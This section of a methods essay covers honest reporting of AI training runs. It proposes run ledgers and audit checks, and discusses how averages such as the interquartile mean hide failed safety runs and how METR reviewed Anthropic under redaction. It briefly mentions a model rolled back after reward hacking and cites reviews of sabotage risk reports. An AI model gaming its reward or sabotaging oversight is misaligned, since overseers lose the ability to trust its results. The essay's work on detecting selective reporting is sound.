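### Existing rules and checklists

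Patterson and colleagues list discarding or replacing runs as a common error in reinforcement learning. When a run diverges, meaning that its weights grow out of control, they tell researchers to find out why rather than simply delete it or rerun it with a new seed. If the settings were too aggressive, the divergence is a result about the algorithm. When a team knows that a run failed because of bad performance, they suggest giving it the worst possible score. They advise doing this carefully, especially with rescaled scores, because one extreme number can dominate an average.

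One attempt to reproduce a well-known 2018 result shows how little outsiders can learn about missing runs. The original paper reported five training runs of a robot-control algorithm on HalfCheetah. The replicators ran it 30 times and got a lower average. They then found that the original code included a phase of random exploration that the paper hadn't mentioned. Adding it brought their average in line with the published one, but their runs still varied more. Their results came closest to the original when they kept only the best 5 of their 30 seeds.

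This doesn't show that the original team selected its seeds. The published spread was the distance between the lowest and highest scores, which grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and 4.1 with 30, so five unselected runs would also have looked more consistent than 30. If the paper had stated how many runs the team started, readers wouldn't have to guess whether it selected among them.

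NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. Two of the 16 items in the April 2026 version bear on run selection. In one, NeurIPS asks authors for error bars or similar evidence and tells them to state which source of variation these capture, such as the initial weights or the split between training and test data. In the other, it asks how much compute each run used, the total, and whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

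The sycophancy team could answer both questions truthfully without revealing its seven missing runs. Its error bars cover three seeds, and it could disclose that the project, like most, used additional compute. The checklist has no question about how many runs failed, how they ended or why the team left them out. Authors may also answer no if they give a reason, and NeurIPS offers the compute needed for error bars as an example. More helpfully, NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which should make it safer to report a collapse.

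Publishing seeds is also common advice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts documenting them among the habits that have proved essential to progress. But a list of the seeds behind a result doesn't show which other seeds the team tried.

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *reforms*, cite evidence from other fields that checklists can improve reporting. Their 32-item checklist is for science that uses machine learning as evidence, and it excludes papers about training methods. Its first item, to state which population a claim covers, would suit those papers too. For an alignment technique, that population is every run of the training recipe.

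### How clinical trials count people

Under CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials in medicine, researchers should include a flow diagram showing how many people they assessed, how many they excluded and why, how many they assigned to each group, how many dropped out, and how many they included in the analysis. The numbers have to add up, so a reader can see if 40 people left the treatment group and only 5 left the control group.

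Many clinical trials also use *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts people in the group they were assigned to even if they stopped the treatment. A drug that makes a fifth of patients too ill to continue would look better if investigators counted only the rest. In the same way, a technique that makes a fifth of training runs collapse would look better if researchers left those runs out.

A flow diagram for the original sycophancy paper would show ten runs started, two collapsed, eight finished, five left out and three reported. The team would have to publish a reason for leaving out the five, and reviewers would find "scores too high" unconvincing.

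Unlike a patient's treatment, a training run can be rolled back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated with new settings. One run can therefore contain several attempts that wouldn't show up in a count of runs, so in this respect training runs need a more detailed record than patients do.

### A ledger with one row per run

A *run ledger* is a list of every run started for a study. The team adds a row when it launches each run, before anyone knows the result, and never deletes the row or reuses its number.

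| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Run number and date | Set at launch |
| Purpose | Tuning, pilot or main study |
| Recipe and starting model | The versions of the code, data and settings, and the checkpoint where training began |
| Seed | The number and the random choices it controls |
| Restarts and changes | The step where training stopped, the checkpoint it resumed from, what the team changed and why, and which results the team had seen |
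| Ending | Finished, collapsed, stopped by the team or lost to a fault, and at which step |
| Reported checkpoint | The step and the rule for choosing it |
| Results | The score on every planned test |
| Use in the paper | Included or excluded, with the reason, and whether the team knew the score when it decided |
| Compute | GPU-hours, including training that a rollback threw away |

Researchers should disclose tuning runs because picking the best settings inflates the reported score. Patterson and colleagues estimate that if 1,000 teams tuned a standard algorithm on a simple control task and each reported the score of its best settings, about 96 percent would overstate the true average.

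Suppose the sycophancy team trains ten more models with its new reward and keeps a ledger this time. It follows its sample plan's rules for rollbacks and failed runs. The main columns might look like this:

| Run | Seed | Restarts and changes | Ending | Gives in on | Use in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8114 | None | Finished | 22% | Included |
| 2 | 2073 | None | Finished | 31% | Included |
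| 3 | 5590 | Hardware fault at step 350; resumed from step 340 with the same settings | Finished | 17% | Included |
| 4 | 1368 | Collapse at step 600; rolled back to step 400, learning rate halved | Finished | 35% | Included |
| 5 | 9421 | None | Finished | 14% | Included |
| 6 | 3307 | Collapse at step 500; rolled back to step 300, learning rate halved | Second collapse at step 720 | No usable model | Included at 40% |
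| 7 | 7752 | None | Stopped at step 90 because it had loaded an outdated reward file | Not tested | Excluded before any test |
| 8 | 4486 | None | Finished | 28% | Included |
| 9 | 6019 | None | Finished | 23% | Included |
| 10 | 2945 | None | Finished | 33% | Included |

The full ledger can go in an appendix. The paper itself needs only a short summary:

> We started ten runs with the new reward. We excluded one before testing because it had loaded an outdated reward file. Of the other nine, eight finished and one failed after a second collapse. Of the eight that finished, one had restarted after a hardware fault and one had been rolled back and resumed at half the learning rate. If we assign the failed run the starting model's rate of 40 percent, the models gave in on an average of 27 percent of questions across the nine runs (95 percent interval 20 to 34). The finished runs ranged from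 14 to 35 percent.

Readers who disagree with one of the team's choices can recalculate the average from the ledger. Leaving out the failed run gives 25.4 percent. Someone who thinks run 4 stopped following the recipe when its learning rate changed can count it as a failure too, which gives 27.6 percent. The best three runs alone would have given 17.7 percent.

Even a small team can keep records like these. Verma worked with only one or a few GPUs and wrote a book of more than 600 pages in which every number has an evidence tag and a path to the record of the run it came from.

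### Averages that drop the dangerous runs

A ledger contains every score, but a paper still has to summarise them. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For *n* scores in ascending order, with *n* divisible by 4, it is

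$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}$$

The interquartile mean was recommended for benchmarks made up of many games, with only a few runs per game. In such benchmarks, one game with an enormous score can dominate the ordinary mean, while the median stays the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean is less affected by extreme scores than the ordinary mean and varies less by chance than the median, so it is a sensible measure of how well an algorithm usually plays.

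The worst-scoring quarter of runs may matter most for safety. Suppose a team trains 20 models to refuse dangerous requests. Sixteen of them comply with 2 percent of the requests, and the other four comply with 60 percent.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 2% |
| Mean | 13.6% |
| Share of models that comply more than 10% of the time | 20% (95 percent interval 6 to 44%) |
| Average of the worst quarter | 48.4% |
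| Worst model | 60% |

The interquartile mean would be the same if all 20 models had complied 2 percent of the time. A recipe can go badly wrong in a quarter of its runs without affecting this statistic. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold, which would show the four bad models.

The share of failed runs is probably the most useful single addition for safety. Researchers should set the threshold for failure before they see the scores and report a confidence interval for the failure rate, since even 20 runs leave it very uncertain.

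The worst run is easy to understand but hard to compare between papers, because a team that trains more models will usually find a worse one. It can still be used to calculate a tolerance bound, which limits the share of runs that would be worse. If the worst of 20 models complies 60 percent of the time, the same formula that applies to clean records gives 95 percent confidence that no more than 14 percent of all runs of the recipe would be worse. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which describe where most runs fall, alongside the median. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks as a team adds runs, however unreliable the recipe is, while a tolerance interval stays wide if the runs differ widely.

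If researchers include failed runs in an average, they should state the score they gave those runs, as the sycophancy team did in its summary. If they have ten runs or fewer, they can list every score.

### Two papers that show their accounts

In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to manage simulated farms. The paper isn't about safety, but few papers explain so clearly which runs they used. Each main result comes from three seeds, which the paper identifies. In one case, a software fault kept the fourth run from producing a checkpoint, so the researchers used a fifth and disclosed that it ran on a different version of the faulty component. They tested every model at the end of its run, or at the point where an automatic rule stopped it early, instead of picking a checkpoint by validation score.

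They also answer the NeurIPS question about compute with figures. The 90 runs behind the main results used 1,054 GPU-hours. Exploratory runs and the earlier parts of resumed runs used another 1,080. The whole project, including preliminary, failed and replaced runs, used 7,721, so the main results account for only 14 percent of the recorded compute.

That leaves about 5,600 GPU-hours outside both groups, enough for almost 480 more runs of average size. New software takes a lot of trial and error, and the team built its final test set after submitting the first version of the paper, so these hours aren't evidence of selection. But a ledger would show how many runs there were and how they ended, which hours alone don't. The total also omits any work the team's tracking software didn't record.

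Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, trained agents to build and debug machine learning systems. They tested the final checkpoint and counted crashed or invalid attempts as failures. The larger model's success rate over 250 attempts rose from 35.6 percent before training to 69.2 percent after it. The paper calls these attempts "runs" but states that the model was not retrained between them. All 250 attempts therefore tested one trained model, and the figures don't measure variation between training runs. Without the statement about retraining, readers could have mistaken the attempts for 250 separate training runs.

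### What frontier developers can keep secret

Publishing a full record of every run would show competitors a frontier developer's costs and methods, and a detailed account of a failed safety test might help someone misuse the model. One compromise is to let outsiders examine the records in confidence and publish their conclusions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried this at Anthropic in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it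 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

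Readers of the assessment therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, which is more than readers of the sycophancy paper know. But they can't check the reasoning, which is a serious limitation because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one. The assessment was also about the speed of research and did not cover how many training runs failed or how the company chose among them, so it shows what kind of access is possible but isn't an example of a run audit.

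Access to a private version of Anthropic's August report allowed METR to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reviewers who see both versions of a document can also judge whether the redactions change its meaning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's review of a later report, published in March 2026, described what the company had cut from the public version (METR, 2026).

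Outside reviewers can protect real secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues to catch mistakes.

Most of the sensitive information in a run ledger is in the settings, data and compute fields. A developer could show those only to reviewers and publish how many runs it started, how many times it rolled back and how many versions failed a safety test. Outsiders need these counts to judge how much selection took place, and a rival would find them far less useful than the restricted details.

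### Who could check the ledger?

A ledger can contain false rows or omit rows. False rows are easier to find because a reviewer can choose several rows at random, ask for the training logs and saved checkpoints, and repeat the tests.

A reviewer can't find runs missing from the ledger by sampling its rows, so they have to check other records. Suppose the ledger accounts for 1,000 GPU-hours, but the computing cluster billed the project for 3,000. The team then has to explain the other 2,000 hours. This check works best for large runs, which are hard to hide. A half-hour run on a researcher's own machine would leave no bill, and a team could charge a larger run to another project.

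Conference reviewers can't compare a run ledger with billing records, because they have neither the time nor access to the records. A university or funder might have them for academic work. Frontier developers may own their computers or rent them under private contracts, so someone would need access inside the company or at its supplier. METR's staff have examined data on Anthropic's training compute, which suggests that the comparison is feasible if a company agrees to it. But agreement may not be enough. The reviewers in the 2025 pilot acknowledged that their practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

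Timestamps from an outside server would also help. When a run starts, the team's software could send the server the run's row, or only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone edited the row. The team then couldn't quietly delete a run after seeing the result. It could still leave a run out from the start, so the comparison with billing records would remain necessary.

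### When there is only one run

Patterson and colleagues argue that a team that can't afford to do an experiment properly should do different research instead. A lab that can afford only one rat, for example, shouldn't publish a study of that rat. This is sound advice for claims about how a technique usually behaves, but a company that can train only one model at full scale still has to show that this model is safe to release.

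The developer can still keep a ledger of the run, with a row for each restart. It can separate hardware faults from rollbacks and publish the settings it planned next to the ones it used, as Meta did for OPT-175B. It can also list the checkpoints it tested and identify the results that led to more training. Anthropic disclosed that it discarded three days of training, which would be one row in such a ledger, but outsiders would still need the other rows. The developer can also train a smaller model with several seeds to roughly estimate how much runs vary, although the variation may be different at full size.

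A public summary might read:

> We trained one model at full scale. We resumed training 14 times after hardware faults and rolled it back three times, twice after a collapse and once after we found reward hacking. We ran our safety tests on four checkpoints. The first three each failed at least one test, and we changed the training after each failure. We released the fourth, which passed all of these tests and two others that we had not used before.

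Outsiders would learn from this that the released version was the fourth one tested, but not the model's size, data or settings. As in the example with an easy and a hard world, the three earlier failures make the pass weaker evidence of alignment, unless the changes between attempts fixed real faults. The two new tests are some evidence that the changes did.
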